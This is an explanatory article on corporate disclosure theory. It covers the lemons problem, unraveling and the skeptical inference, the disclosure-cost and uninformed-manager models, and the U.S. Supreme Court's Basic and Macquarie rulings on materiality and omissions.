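# Verifiable disclosure, unraveling and strategic silence in corporate reporting

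## What must companies report, and what may they keep to themselves?

Corporate disclosure is a company's release of information to outsiders, mostly investors who own its shares or might buy them. The law requires some disclosure and leaves the rest to the company's managers, who know far more about the business than outsiders do and usually want a high share price. Economists have long studied what outsiders can infer, especially from what a company leaves out. The best-known result, from 1981, is that a company able to prove what it knows will reveal all of it, including bad news, because investors would otherwise assume the worst. Real companies do withhold information, so at least one of the assumptions behind that result must fail in practice.

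### The used-car problem

The starting point is "The Market for 'Lemons'", a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof about used cars. The owner knows whether a car is good and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. This lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale, so buyers cut their offers, and the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too.

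Suppose, for example, that cars are worth anything from $0 to $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and that buyers value any car at 25% more than its owner does. Every sale could leave both sides better off, so every car ought to be sold. At a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $3,000 on average to their owners and $3,750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $6,000. At a price of $3,000, the average car on offer is worth only $1,875 to a buyer. Whatever the price, the average car on offer is worth less than that to a buyer, so the market disappears.

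Real used-car markets survive because people also sell good cars when they move abroad or need cash, and because buyers bring a mechanic. But the same problem arises with shares. Jiang, in *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides on disclosure, applies Akerlof's point to firms: if managers know more than the market and disclose nothing, the market breaks down. The owner of a good car would like to be able to prove that it is good, and so would the manager of a good firm.

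### Claims that outsiders can check

Verifiable disclosure is a statement that outsiders can check, so the party making it may withhold it but cannot falsify it. A company's report of $40 million in sales last quarter is verifiable if an auditor can check it against the invoices and bank records. Cheap talk is a statement that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. An example is a chief executive telling investors that the staff have never been more excited about the future, since the executive would probably say the same in a bad year. Economists call the party that holds the information the sender, here usually a manager, and the party that acts on it the receiver, here usually an investor.

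Jiang adds an intermediate case, costly misreporting, in which the manager can misstate the facts but suffers some loss for doing so. Much of what companies publish probably fits this case, since auditors miss things and a determined manager can forge an invoice. The assumption that disclosed facts are true is a simplification, and its accuracy depends on how well those facts are checked.

Guidance, a manager's public forecast of the firm's coming earnings or sales, is harder to classify. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, treat it as hard information because investors can compare the forecast with the financial report that follows, and because a manager who forecasts in bad faith risks penalties for securities fraud. They cite earlier research in which 78% of forecasts gave a number and the rest were qualitative, and in which forecasts accounted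 for 16% of the quarterly variance in the average firm's stock return, so investors evidently take them seriously. Still, a forecast is harder to check than a sales figure. A manager who predicts earnings of $1.00 a share and then reports $0.80 may have been honest and unlucky, and outsiders will find it difficult to tell. Managers can also choose how precise to be. A forecast of $0.90 to $1.10 conveys less than a forecast of $1.00 but is easier to meet.

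### Who reports to whom

Managers write the reports, and outside auditors check the accounts in them. Investors read the reports or rely on analysts, who study companies and publish forecasts and recommendations. In the United States, companies file the reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. The SEC posts them online for everyone, including customers deciding whether a supplier will last and rivals looking for useful information. Companies may also owe separate reports to the agencies that approve their products, and much of that material never reaches investors.

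The SEC's Form 10-K is the annual report, with audited accounts. Form 10-Q is the quarterly report, filed for each of the first three quarters of a company's financial year. Companies use Form 8-K to report urgent events, such as a default on debt, and generally have four business days to file it. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal to change the rules, describes the current requirements for the quarterly report. It is due 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends, depending on the type of company. It contains accounts, management's discussion of the results, legal proceedings, material changes in the risks the business faces, and certifications by the top executive and the top finance officer.

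A sales figure is somewhat better verified in a company's annual report (10-K) than in a quarterly report (10-Q), because the annual accounts are audited and the quarterly accounts need only be reviewed by an independent accountant. An auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company fairly, while an accountant doing a review reports only whether they noticed anything that needs material correction.

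Companies release much of the information that moves share prices outside these forms. Federal securities law imposes no general duty to announce earnings before the quarterly report, hold a conference call about them or give guidance. Companies mostly announce their earnings anyway. Among 5,455 companies counted by the SEC, larger ones issued an earnings release with about 92% of their quarterly and annual reports, and smaller ones with about 56%. No accountant has to review these releases, yet research cited by the SEC finds that the market reacts mainly to them, and much less to a 10-Q that repeats the numbers a week later. The New York Stock Exchange does require its listed companies to issue an earnings release once their interim accounts are ready, and it expects them to release quickly any news likely to affect their shares materially.

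The boundary between compulsory and voluntary reporting also changes over time. The SEC required only half-yearly reports from 1955 to 1970, then switched to quarterly ones, and in May 2026 proposed letting each company choose. Its argument is partly about the cost of compliance. In a 2019 survey by the Nasdaq exchange, the median company spent 300 staff hours and $75,000 each quarter on it. The proposal was still pending in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of Wharton professors believed the SEC was overstating the benefits and understating the harms. Whether compulsory reporting makes companies more transparent is a disputed empirical question. After Britain dropped its quarterly requirement in 2014, fewer than 10% of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports by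 the end of 2015.

### Which facts are material

Many duties to disclose, and nearly all of the law of securities fraud, apply only to material facts, which roughly means facts likely to matter to a reasonable investor. In the leading case, officers and directors of Basic Incorporated began discussing a possible merger with Combustion Engineering in September 1976. In 1977 and 1978 Basic made three public statements denying that it was negotiating a merger or knew of any development that would explain the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer from Combustion of $46 a share. People who had sold their shares in the meantime, at prices that began around $20 and ended just over $30, sued.

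In *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. For an event that may or may not happen, materiality depends on how probable the event is and how big it would be. The Court rejected Basic's argument that merger talks are not material until the two companies have agreed on price and structure.

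If a share trades at $20 and might attract a bid at $46, even a one-in-ten chance of the bid adds $2.60, or 13%, to the share's expected value, and most investors would want to know about that. This arithmetic is only an illustration. The Court declined to set a formula and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply the new test to the facts.

The Court also did not want the standard for materiality to be too low, because managers might then bury shareholders in trivia to stay safe, making the important facts harder to find. It held that denying a fact does not make it material, so a false statement about something no reasonable investor would care about is not securities fraud.

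### When a company may stay silent

The main anti-fraud rule is the SEC's Rule 10b-5. Rule 10b-5(b) bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also bans half-truths, which omit a material fact and so make something the company did state misleading. According to a footnote in *Basic*, "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5," and "no comment" is generally equivalent to silence.

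Legal silence can still reveal what a company wants to hide. The U.S. Supreme Court conceded in the same footnote that if a company truthfully denies merger rumors when there are no talks, and answers "no comment" when there are some, then "no comment" may well amount to an admission. A company can avoid this by answering "no comment" every time, even when a denial would be both true and convenient. Investors may not have believed even Basic's flat denials. Justice White, dissenting in part, pointed out that the stock kept reaching record highs during the fourteen months when the company was issuing them.

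A dispute over Macquarie Infrastructure raised the question of what happens when a company stays silent despite a duty to speak. Macquarie owned a subsidiary that stored bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents in the years that followed. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was in decline, and its share price fell by around 41%. The sulfur rule was public, but the investor Moab Partners accused Macquarie of concealing how much of its storage business depended on the fuel the rule would affect.

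Moab relied on Item 303, an SEC rule that requires companies to describe known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. But the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. et al. v. Moab Partners, L. P., et al* (2024), held unanimously that violating Item 303 is not enough for a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5(b). The investor must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court explained that a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake commits a pure omission, while one who tells them only that he had dessert tells a half-truth. It also gave the example of a land seller who mentions two new roads planned near the property but leaves out a third that might run through the middle of it.

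Moab and the federal government argued that investors know Item 303 requires companies to list every known trend, so when a report mentions none, they infer that there are none. On this view, silence is grounds for suspicion when disclosure is voluntary, but reassuring when disclosure is required and investors trust companies to obey. A company that breaks the duty benefits from that reassurance. The Court rejected this as a reading of the rule because it would remove the requirement of a misleading statement, but it did not rule on whether investors actually reason this way. The 41% fall suggests that many investors had not been assuming the worst, although the announcement may have contained other bad news.

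The decision does not make such silence lawful. The SEC can still act against a company that violates Item 303. Investors can still sue over pure omissions under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which expressly penalizes leaving a required fact out of a registration statement, the document a company files when it sells securities to the public.

The Court also left open what counts as a "statement made", when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, and whether the other two parts of Rule 10b-5, which deal with fraudulent schemes and practices, reach pure omissions. These questions matter a lot in practice. The Court's example of a pure omission is a company that fails to file its management discussion at all, which is rare. A company that does file one makes many statements in it, and a capable lawyer will look for one that the missing fact turns into a half-truth.

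### Putting a price on silence

Companies are often allowed to stay silent, so investors need a way to value those that do. This valuation relies mostly on two ideas from probability and game theory.

The first is the conditional expected value. The expected value of an uncertain number is its average, with each possible value weighted by its probability. For a fair die it is 3.5. If someone looks at the die and truthfully reports that it shows three or less, only 1, 2 and 3 remain possible, and the average falls to 2. That is the expected value conditional on "three or less". In the used-car example, $3,000 was the expected value of a car to its owner, conditional on the owner being willing to sell at $6,000.

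For a company that discloses nothing, the event is the silence itself. Writing *v* for the value of the firm, the silence price, meaning the value that investors put on a firm that discloses nothing, is

silence price = E[*v* | the firm stays silent]

where E stands for expected value and the vertical bar for "given that". Suppose firms are worth anything from $0 to $100 million, in an even spread. If firms fall silent at random, a silent one is worth $50 million on average. If only firms worth less than $40 million stay silent, the right figure is $20 million. Investors therefore can't price silence without a view about which firms choose it. The managers, meanwhile, are looking at the silence price to decide whether to keep quiet.

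An equilibrium is a way out of this circle. It is a combination of choices and beliefs in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice, and everyone's beliefs about each other are correct. A price of $6,000 was not an equilibrium in the car market, because buyers would pay it only if they were wrong about which cars were on offer. For disclosure, an equilibrium consists of a rule for which firms disclose and a silence price. The price must be right for the firms that stay silent under the rule, and no firm can want to switch at that price. The definition doesn't settle whether real managers and investors ever reach an equilibrium.

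## Why would a company reveal bad news that nobody can force out of it?

A company will volunteer bad news if investors would otherwise assume something worse. In a simple example, five firms are worth $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $5 million. Investors can't tell them apart, so they consider each value equally likely. Every manager knows what their own firm is worth, can prove it for free, and wants the highest possible price.

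If no firm discloses, a silent firm is worth $3 million on average, which sets the silence price. The managers of the two best firms can get a higher price by proving their value, so they do. Investors who understand this infer that any firm still silent is worth $3 million or less, and the silence price falls to $2 million. The managers of the $3 million firm now have a reason to disclose, and once they do, the managers of the $2 million firm have one too.

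| Firms still silent ($ millions) | Silence price ($ millions) | Firms that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

This is unraveling, the step-by-step process by which every type of sender except the worst chooses to disclose. The $1 million firm can disclose or not, since investors will value it at $1 million either way.

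A manager who can follow this reasoning discloses at once, without waiting for the rounds to play out. Only the last row of the table is an equilibrium. In the third row, the $2 million firm could raise its price by $500,000 by disclosing. Its news is bad, because it is worth less than the average firm, but its price would be even lower if it stayed silent.

### A proof for any range of values

The same thing happens when firms' values vary continuously from *a* to *b*. Let *P* be the silence price, and suppose that in some equilibrium a sizeable share of firms stays silent. A firm worth more than *P* would gain by disclosing, so every silent firm is worth *P* or less. But investors' beliefs are correct in equilibrium, so *P* is also the average value of the silent firms. Both can be true only if every silent firm is worth exactly *P*. With continuous values, the share of such firms is zero,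 which contradicts the assumption that a sizeable share stays silent.

So *P* must equal *a*. If *P* were higher, firms worth between *a* and *P* would prefer silence, and they would again make up a sizeable share.

Jiang expresses this as an equation for the disclosure threshold, *v\**, below which firms stay silent. A firm at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so *v\** = E[*v* | *v* ≤ *v\**]. If firm values are spread evenly from $0 to $100 million, the average below any threshold is half the threshold, so the equation holds only when the threshold is zero. If firms worth less than $40 million stayed silent, for example, investors would price silent firms at $20 million, and a firm worth $30 million would gain $10 million by disclosing.

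Besides giving full proof or staying silent, managers can make statements that are true but vague. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The label "at least six apples" would be true of a box of fifty. But a seller with more than six apples would have claimed more, so a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six. The buyer also concludes that a box with no label is empty.

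Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a proof that covers every vague statement at once. Applied to firms, the proof starts with each firm's ability to prove its exact value, which means that in equilibrium no firm's price is below its value. Investors' beliefs are correct, so prices equal values on average across all firms. Since no price is below value, none can be above it either, so every firm's price equals its value, whatever its manager says.

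### Where the argument came from

Unraveling works like Akerlof's used-car market, except that the good sellers leave the pool by proving their quality instead of keeping their cars. Kip Viscusi made this connection in a 1978 note on lemons markets with quality certification. *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) applied the idea to corporate takeovers, where the law may require a bidder to state its purpose in buying the shares.

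Grossman's own paper generalized the takeover result to a monopolist selling a new product to strangers. Even if such a seller has no reputation and no hope of repeat business, it can't profit from keeping quiet, because buyers can interpret its silence by reasoning from its motives alone. This is more surprising than the same result under competition, where good sellers have a fairly obvious reason to stand out.

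Grossman also considered quality that is expensive to verify. A lawyer can't easily prove that she is good, but she can offer to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. Buyers can then be as suspicious of anything less than a full guarantee as they would be of silence about verifiable quality. Grossman was surprised that sellers don't offer guarantees more often.

Milgrom introduced the term "persuasion game" for any situation in which an interested party chooses which true facts to show a decision-maker. He also ruled out an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman says, so the salesman says nothing useful. He did this by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to any report the salesman might make, even an unexpected one.

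His second result is less encouraging. If a salesman has many facts to show and the buyer can take in only a few, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the best ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a company with ten divisions reports growth of 12%, 9% and 7% for three of them, investors with time for only three figures should assume that the other seven each grew by 7% or less. This gives them a reasonable opinion of the company but little idea of how badly its worst division is doing.

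Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) then asked what happens when the receiver is less shrewd. They defined a verifiable message as any set of possibilities that includes the truth, a definition Titova and Zhang (2025) still use in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*. They proposed that competition between senders with opposing interests, as in a courtroom, could substitute for the receiver's skepticism. *Paul Milgrom*, an encyclopedia article, gives the conditions under which opposing parties will bring out the truth. Both must have the same information and be able to prove it, and one must prefer the decision that even a naive judge would reach with all the facts. For a company, the opponent might be a short seller, an investor who profits when the share price falls. Short sellers rarely know as much as the managers do, so the condition of equal information is hard to meet.

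### Six premises

The classic result depends on six premises:

1. Outsiders can check the claim. If the $2 million firm could announce a value of $5 million and get away with it, investors would have no reason to believe any announcement.
2. Disclosure is free. The $2 million firm gains only $500,000 by separating itself from the $1 million firm, so it would stay silent if the proof cost $600,000.
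3. Outsiders know that the firm is informed. Otherwise a silent manager may simply have nothing to show.
4. Outsiders know which way the firm wants their beliefs to move.
5. Outsiders draw the skeptical inference, which is that whatever the firm withheld must be unfavorable. If investors never get past the first row of the table, the worst firms can hide behind a price of $3 million.
6. The firm did not choose what there is to know.

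Theorists have been relaxing these premises ever since. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) cites fourteen papers from 1983 to 2013 whose additions to the model stop the unraveling.

Premise 3 is a stronger assumption than it looks. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can verify both the facts and the statement "I have reported everything I know." An auditor who can confirm a sales figure usually can't confirm that no worrying memo exists. The receiver also has to know what to ask about. Grossman's example is a house, which can have so many defects that no buyer could list them all. He thought this was the best argument for a law requiring sellers to disclose. He considered such a law unnecessary when buyers can name the relevant facts and disclosure costs nothing.

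Premise 4 usually holds for share prices, since managers mostly want them high. But a manager who plans to buy the company wants a low price, and investors may not know about the plan. If they don't know whether the manager wants a high or low price, they can't tell which news the manager would most want to hide.

*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives a political example. A centrist incumbent knows whether conditions favor a left-wing or a right-wing challenger, which are equally likely, and can prove it or stay silent. The voter gets a payoff of 1 from electing the challenger whom conditions favor, 0 from electing the other challenger and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. The incumbent loses if either is proved, and so prefers silence in both cases. The voter can still force the truth out by treating silence as at least 90% likely to mean, say, "left". This is a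 legitimate equilibrium, but the belief is arbitrary, because the incumbent has just as much reason to stay silent when conditions favor the right. The paper's test for credible equilibria eliminates this one and leaves only the equilibrium in which the incumbent stays silent and wins.

Ben-Porath and colleagues show why premise 6 matters. A manager secretly chooses between a safe project worth $4 million and a gamble with equal odds of being worth nothing or $6 million, which averages $3 million. The manager cares about the share price before the outcome becomes public, and may get early proof of how the project turned out.

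If investors expect the safe project, they value a silent firm at $4 million. A manager who gambles instead can reveal a $6 million result or keep the $4 million price by hiding a failure. If early proof arrives half the time, gambling brings an average price of $4.5 million, so the manager is tempted to gamble. But as long as early proof arrives no more than half the time, the only equilibrium is one in which the manager gambles and investors expect it. The average price is then $3 million, a quarter less than the safe project is worth. This outcome also depends on premise 3 failing, since investors who knew that the manager had the result would not value a silent firm at $4 million.

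### Decisions that are yes or no

Besides the six premises, the proof requires share prices to respond to every small improvement in investors' beliefs. Many decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether a bank approves a loan or a regulator approves a drug, so a small improvement in beliefs may not change them.

Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, describe a seller whose product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, the seller profits only if the buyer takes a bundle of the product and an add-on, and the buyer wants the bundle only if the product's expected quality is at least 0.75. If the seller always reveals the exact quality, the buyer takes the bundle 25% of the time.

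Now suppose a seller with any quality above 0.5 proves only that it is above 0.5. The average quality in that group is 0.75, so the buyer is just willing to buy, and a sale happens 50% of the time. A seller with a quality of 0.95 could prove it but would gain nothing, because it already has the sale. A seller with a quality of 0.4 can't truthfully join the group. The unraveling never starts, because the best sellers have no reason to leave the group. In half of these sales, the buyer gets something she would have refused if she had known its quality.

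Full revelation is an equilibrium here too. If the buyer assumes the lowest quality consistent with any vague claim, she treats "above 0.5" as barely above 0.5 and doesn't buy, so only sellers who can prove at least 0.75 make a sale. A lender known to reject vague applications can therefore expect precise ones. But the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs, and Shishkin and colleagues find that the seller's profit can be anything between the two extremes.

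The 50% figure is also the most the seller could achieve by committing, before learning the quality, to a rule about what to report. Commitment normally helps a sender, because it lets the sender stick to a rule even when doing so hurts in the case at hand. Titova and Zhang prove that it adds nothing when the receiver has two options and the facts vary continuously. They consider outcomes in which each state of the facts leads to one definite decision. Such an outcome is an equilibrium if the sender never does worse than they would by proving the truth, and if the receiver's decision is the best one given what she learns from the message. With two options, some version of the best outcome under commitment always meets both conditions.

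The equivalence can fail when the facts fall into only a few categories. In Titova and Zhang's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, the judge wants the right verdict, and 30% of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who could commit to a rule would recommend convicting every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones, chosen at random. Half of the recommended defendants would then be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so 60% of all defendants would be convicted. Without commitment, the prosecutor will always recommend convicting an innocent defendant. The judge then stops trusting the recommendation and convicts only the 30% whom the prosecutor can prove guilty. If the evidence came in many fine gradations, the prosecutor could recommend conviction in certain weak cases and not in others, without randomizing.

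It can also fail when the receiver has more than two options. In a richer version of the product example, the buyer will also take the product without the add-on if its expected quality is between 0.5 and 0.75. When this smaller sale earns half as much as the bundle, the seller can still do as well as under commitment. In the best scheme, sellers with qualities between 0.25 and about 0.31 get the bundle sale by making the same statement as the very best sellers. When the smaller sale earns 60% as much, the ideal scheme would give some sellers with qualities above 0.75 only the smaller sale, but they would rather prove their quality and sell the bundle. The loss is small, though, as the seller's average profit is about 0.609 of a bundle sale, compared with 0.6125 under commitment and 0.40 under full revelation.

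### When the other side names the price

In the stock market many investors compete to buy, so a firm that proves it is worth $5 million gets $5 million. Proof is much less attractive when it goes to a single party who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) study this situation in *From Design to Disclosure*, where the main example is a customer who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a product. If she proves it is worth $80 to her, he charges $80 and she gains nothing. A company that shows its only possible lender the most interest it can pay is in a similar position.

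Suppose that customers' values are evenly spread from $0 to $100 and that the product costs nothing to make. Without disclosure, the monopolist does best by charging $50, and half of the customers buy. If customers with values below $50 can prove only that their values are below $50, the monopolist offers them a price of $25, and half of them buy. The other customers stay silent and pay $50 as before. The monopolist and some of the customers are better off, and nobody is worse off. Silence now indicates a high value, but it doesn't unravel, because a customer who proves her exact value pays all of it, and the monopolist can respond to any other unexpected claim by assuming the highest value consistent with it.

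This is one of many equilibria. Ali and colleagues prove that if some way of revealing information could produce a given pair of average payoffs, an equilibrium with voluntary disclosure can produce it too, at least approximately. The result requires that the sender never strictly gain by revealing everything, along with some technical conditions on beliefs and payoffs. The possible outcomes include some close to the best the customer could have designed for herself, as well as full revelation, which leaves her with nothing. Similarly, the right to show genetic test results to a monopoly insurer may get a person a better contract, or it may leave them worse off than if nobody could disclose at all.

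## When does staying silent pay?

Staying silent pays when disclosure would cost a firm more than it adds to the share price, or when investors can't tell whether a silent firm is withholding news or has none. The classic result excludes both situations by assuming that disclosure is free (premise 2) and that outsiders know the firm is informed (premise 3). Economists relaxed these premises in the 1980s, and the resulting models are still the standard explanations of why firms withhold news.

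### When disclosure is expensive

Disclosure can cost money directly, as in auditors' fees, but economists mostly mean the proprietary cost, the harm a firm suffers when rivals, regulators or litigants use what it discloses. A company that proves it earns a 40% margin on a product gives rivals a reason to copy it. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Robert Verrecchia, in a 1983 paper, worked out how such a cost affects unraveling.

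Suppose again that firms are worth anything from $0 to $100 million, in an even spread. Counting in units of $100 million, values run from 0 to 1. Disclosure costs *c*, and firms worth less than a threshold *v\** stay silent, so a silent firm is worth *v\**/2 on average. A firm exactly at the threshold ends up with *v\** − *c* if it discloses and *v\**/2 if it doesn't. The two are equal when

*v\** = 2*c*

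When disclosure costs 0.1, or $10 million, the least valuable fifth of firms stay silent, and investors value each of them at $10 million. A firm worth $19 million stays silent because proving its value would leave it with only $9 million. Investors value the silent firms correctly on average, but they can't tell the $19 million firm from one worth $1 million. Once the cost reaches $50 million, no firm discloses.

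The threshold depends on the disclosure cost, not the range of firm values. If firms were worth up to $200 million, a $10 million cost would still silence those worth less than $20 million, but they would now be only the lowest tenth. Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) summarizes Verrecchia's later result that more precise information lowers the threshold because withholding it hurts the share price more. Zhu's lecture slides on Verrecchia's 1983 paper suggest a link between disclosure costs and late reporting. If news becomes less useful to rivals as it ages, the cost of disclosing it falls, and a firm may eventually publish what it first withheld.

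Jovanovic concluded that firms disclose too much. In the example, the average price is $50 million whether or not anyone discloses, since investors are right on average. Disclosure only moves money from worse firms to better ones, and four-fifths of firms pay $10 million each to disclose, an average loss of $8 million across all firms. Jovanovic reached the same conclusion for information that has uses besides setting prices. He found no case for mandatory disclosure and thought the government should subsidize sales made without disclosure. He warned that these results seem to depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that nobody can lie.

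### When the firm may have nothing to disclose

Managers also withhold information that rivals couldn't use, such as forecasts of annual earnings, whose release would move the share price without changing the earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that they can do this because investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed Dye's model further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

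Let *q* be the share of firms that are uninformed. They have to stay silent, and they are worth 1/2 on average. The other firms can disclose for free, so they do it whenever their value is above the silence price, which makes the threshold *v\** equal to the silence price. The firms that withhold make up a share (1 − *q*)*v\** of all firms and are worth *v\**/2 on average. For the silence price to be correct, the amount by which it undervalues the uninformed firms must equal the amount by which it overvalues the withholders:

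*q*(1/2 − *v\**) = (1 − *q*)*v\** × *v\**/2

This simplifies to *q*(1 − *v\**)² = *v\**², which gives

*v\** = √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

| Uninformed firms (*q*) | Threshold and silence price | Firms that withhold | All silent firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 9% | 10% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 16% | 20% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |

A few uninformed firms allow many more informed ones to withhold what they know. When one firm in a hundred is uninformed, nine others withhold and pass as uninformed. The share of firms that withhold falls roughly with the square root of the uninformed share, so even if only one firm in 10,000 is uninformed, about 1% still withhold.

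This comes at the expense of the uninformed firms. When they make up 4% of all firms, they are worth $50 million on average but sell for $17 million, while the average withholder is worth $8 million and sells for the same price. An uninformed manager would like to prove that they have nothing to disclose, but usually can't.

In equilibrium, investors in this model value a silent firm at the lowest price that any disclosure threshold could justify. Economists call this the minimum principle. Suppose 4% of firms are uninformed. If investors believed that every informed firm discloses, they would value a silent firm at $50 million. If they believed that informed firms worth less than $10 million withhold, they would value it at $18 million. The value reaches its minimum of $17 million at the equilibrium threshold, then rises to $19 million for a threshold of $30 million.

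*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) explains part of this movement. A higher threshold makes a silent sender more likely to be concealing something, but it also means that some of the concealed news is better. Adding a firm to the silent group lowers the group's average value if the firm is worth less than that average, and raises it if the firm is worth more. The average is therefore lowest when the withholders are exactly the informed firms worth less than the average. When disclosure is free, those are the firms that gain by withholding. The principle doesn't extend to costly disclosure. With a $10 million cost, the silence price is $10 million, and it would be lower if fewer firms stayed silent.

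### Waiting for other people's news

The silence price can change when investors learn something from another source. Suppose a competitor reports terrible sales, and investors cut their valuation of a silent firm from $17 million to $10 million. A manager who has been withholding proof that the firm is worth $14 million now has a reason to publish it. Jung and Kwon pointed out that managers who respond to bad news from elsewhere by proving that things are not as bad as feared had probably been withholding the information.

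*Endogenous information flows and the clustering of announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) studies managers who know that public news about their market is coming. A firm can't take back a disclosure. As Acharya explains in a summary of the paper, a manager who reveals good news today gives up the chance that the public news will raise the silent firm's price even higher. If the public news is bad, the manager can disclose then. Waiting is therefore valuable, so there may be a blackout before the public news in which no firm discloses anything voluntarily.

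Bad public news can then trigger a burst of disclosures, while good public news slows them. This would explain why earnings warnings in an industry tend to cluster and good announcements don't, and why share prices fall together more than they rise together. Acharya and his coauthors find that the clustering arises only if firms could also disclose before the public news came out.

Timing can also affect how investors interpret a disclosure. Ilan Guttman, Ilan Kremer and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2014) modeled a manager who may learn several facts over time. In their model, investors respond more favorably to a fact disclosed later, even though the time the manager learns it is unrelated to the firm's value.

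### Both frictions as a private cost

In 2001 the theory was still in pieces. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of the field, found no central paradigm, only a mixture of highly stylized models that each addressed a small part of the problem. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, now bring many of these models together. They give each firm a disclosure cost *c* that its manager knows and investors don't. The firm discloses if its value minus this cost is at least the silence price *P*, so

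*P* = E[*v* | *v* − *c* < *P*]

If every firm has the same disclosure cost, the model is Verrecchia's. If the cost is zero for some firms and infinite for the rest, the model is Dye's, because an uninformed manager can't disclose at all. Akerlof's used-car market also fits. An owner who keeps the car is like a firm that discloses, and the cost is the gain from trade that the owner gives up.

In the older models, no firm discloses a value below a fixed threshold, yet real firms often publish very bad news. When disclosure costs vary across firms, a firm worth $15 million may disclose because it can do so cheaply, while a firm worth $50 million stays silent because its news would help a rival. The cost can even be negative, for example if silence would expose the firm to lawsuits, and such a firm may disclose a value below the silence price. Estimates from management forecasts, covered in a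 later section, support the idea that costs differ widely and that investors can't see them.

Uncertainty about the business also affects silence differently under the two frictions. Doubling the range of values halves the silent share in the fixed-cost example but leaves it unchanged in Dye's model, where the threshold also doubles. Uncertainty about disclosure costs can reduce disclosure. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest this may explain why firms became more reluctant to disclose during the COVID-19 outbreak.

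The paper also shows that a positive disclosure cost doesn't always stop the unraveling, contrary to a common belief. The unraveling stops only when the cost exceeds what the firm at the threshold gains by disclosing, which is the gap between its value and the average value of the firms below it. With evenly spread values, this gap is half the threshold, so it shrinks toward zero as the threshold falls, and even a small cost eventually exceeds it. But if disastrous values are common enough, the gap may never fall below the cost.

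In one of the paper's examples, values follow a Laplace distribution, in which extreme values are more common than under the usual bell curve. The gap between the threshold firm's value and the average value of silent firms is exactly 1, in the example's units, for any threshold below the average of all values, and larger for thresholds above it. If disclosure costs 0.5, the firm at the threshold always gains by disclosing, so the unraveling never stops.

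Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, describe a case at the other extreme. Their senders can pay to prove how recently they observed something that keeps changing, such as a borrower's creditworthiness. A day-old observation is much better than a ten-day-old one, but a 300-day-old observation is barely better than a 310-day-old one. Because the difference between observations of neighboring ages shrinks toward zero as they get older, any positive cost of proof rules out full disclosure.

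Some distributions allow more than one equilibrium. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example with a fixed cost of 3 and silence prices of about 2.9, 3.7 and 5.8. In the middle equilibrium, a higher cost leads to more disclosure. They argue for the equilibrium with the highest silence price, because managers in either of the others could reasonably ask investors to interpret their silence more generously. That interpretation would be correct for exactly the managers who would benefit from it. This rule always selects some withholding over full disclosure when both are possible. The rule is plausible, but nothing in the model forces investors to follow it.

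### When investors misread the news

The models so far assume that investors understand a disclosure perfectly. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), investors instead receive the firm's true value plus a random error. Investors who know that only firms above a certain value disclose will attribute a very low reading partly to error. A weak firm that discloses therefore gets, on average, a price above its true value. And if nearly every firm discloses, a silent firm must be among the very worst.

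These effects can make disclosure so attractive to weak firms that they all disclose despite a small cost. At higher costs there are generally two equilibria, and in the one with more disclosure, raising the cost increases disclosure further. This happens because the firm at the threshold must gain enough from disclosing to cover the higher cost, and in this equilibrium the gain is larger when the threshold is lower.

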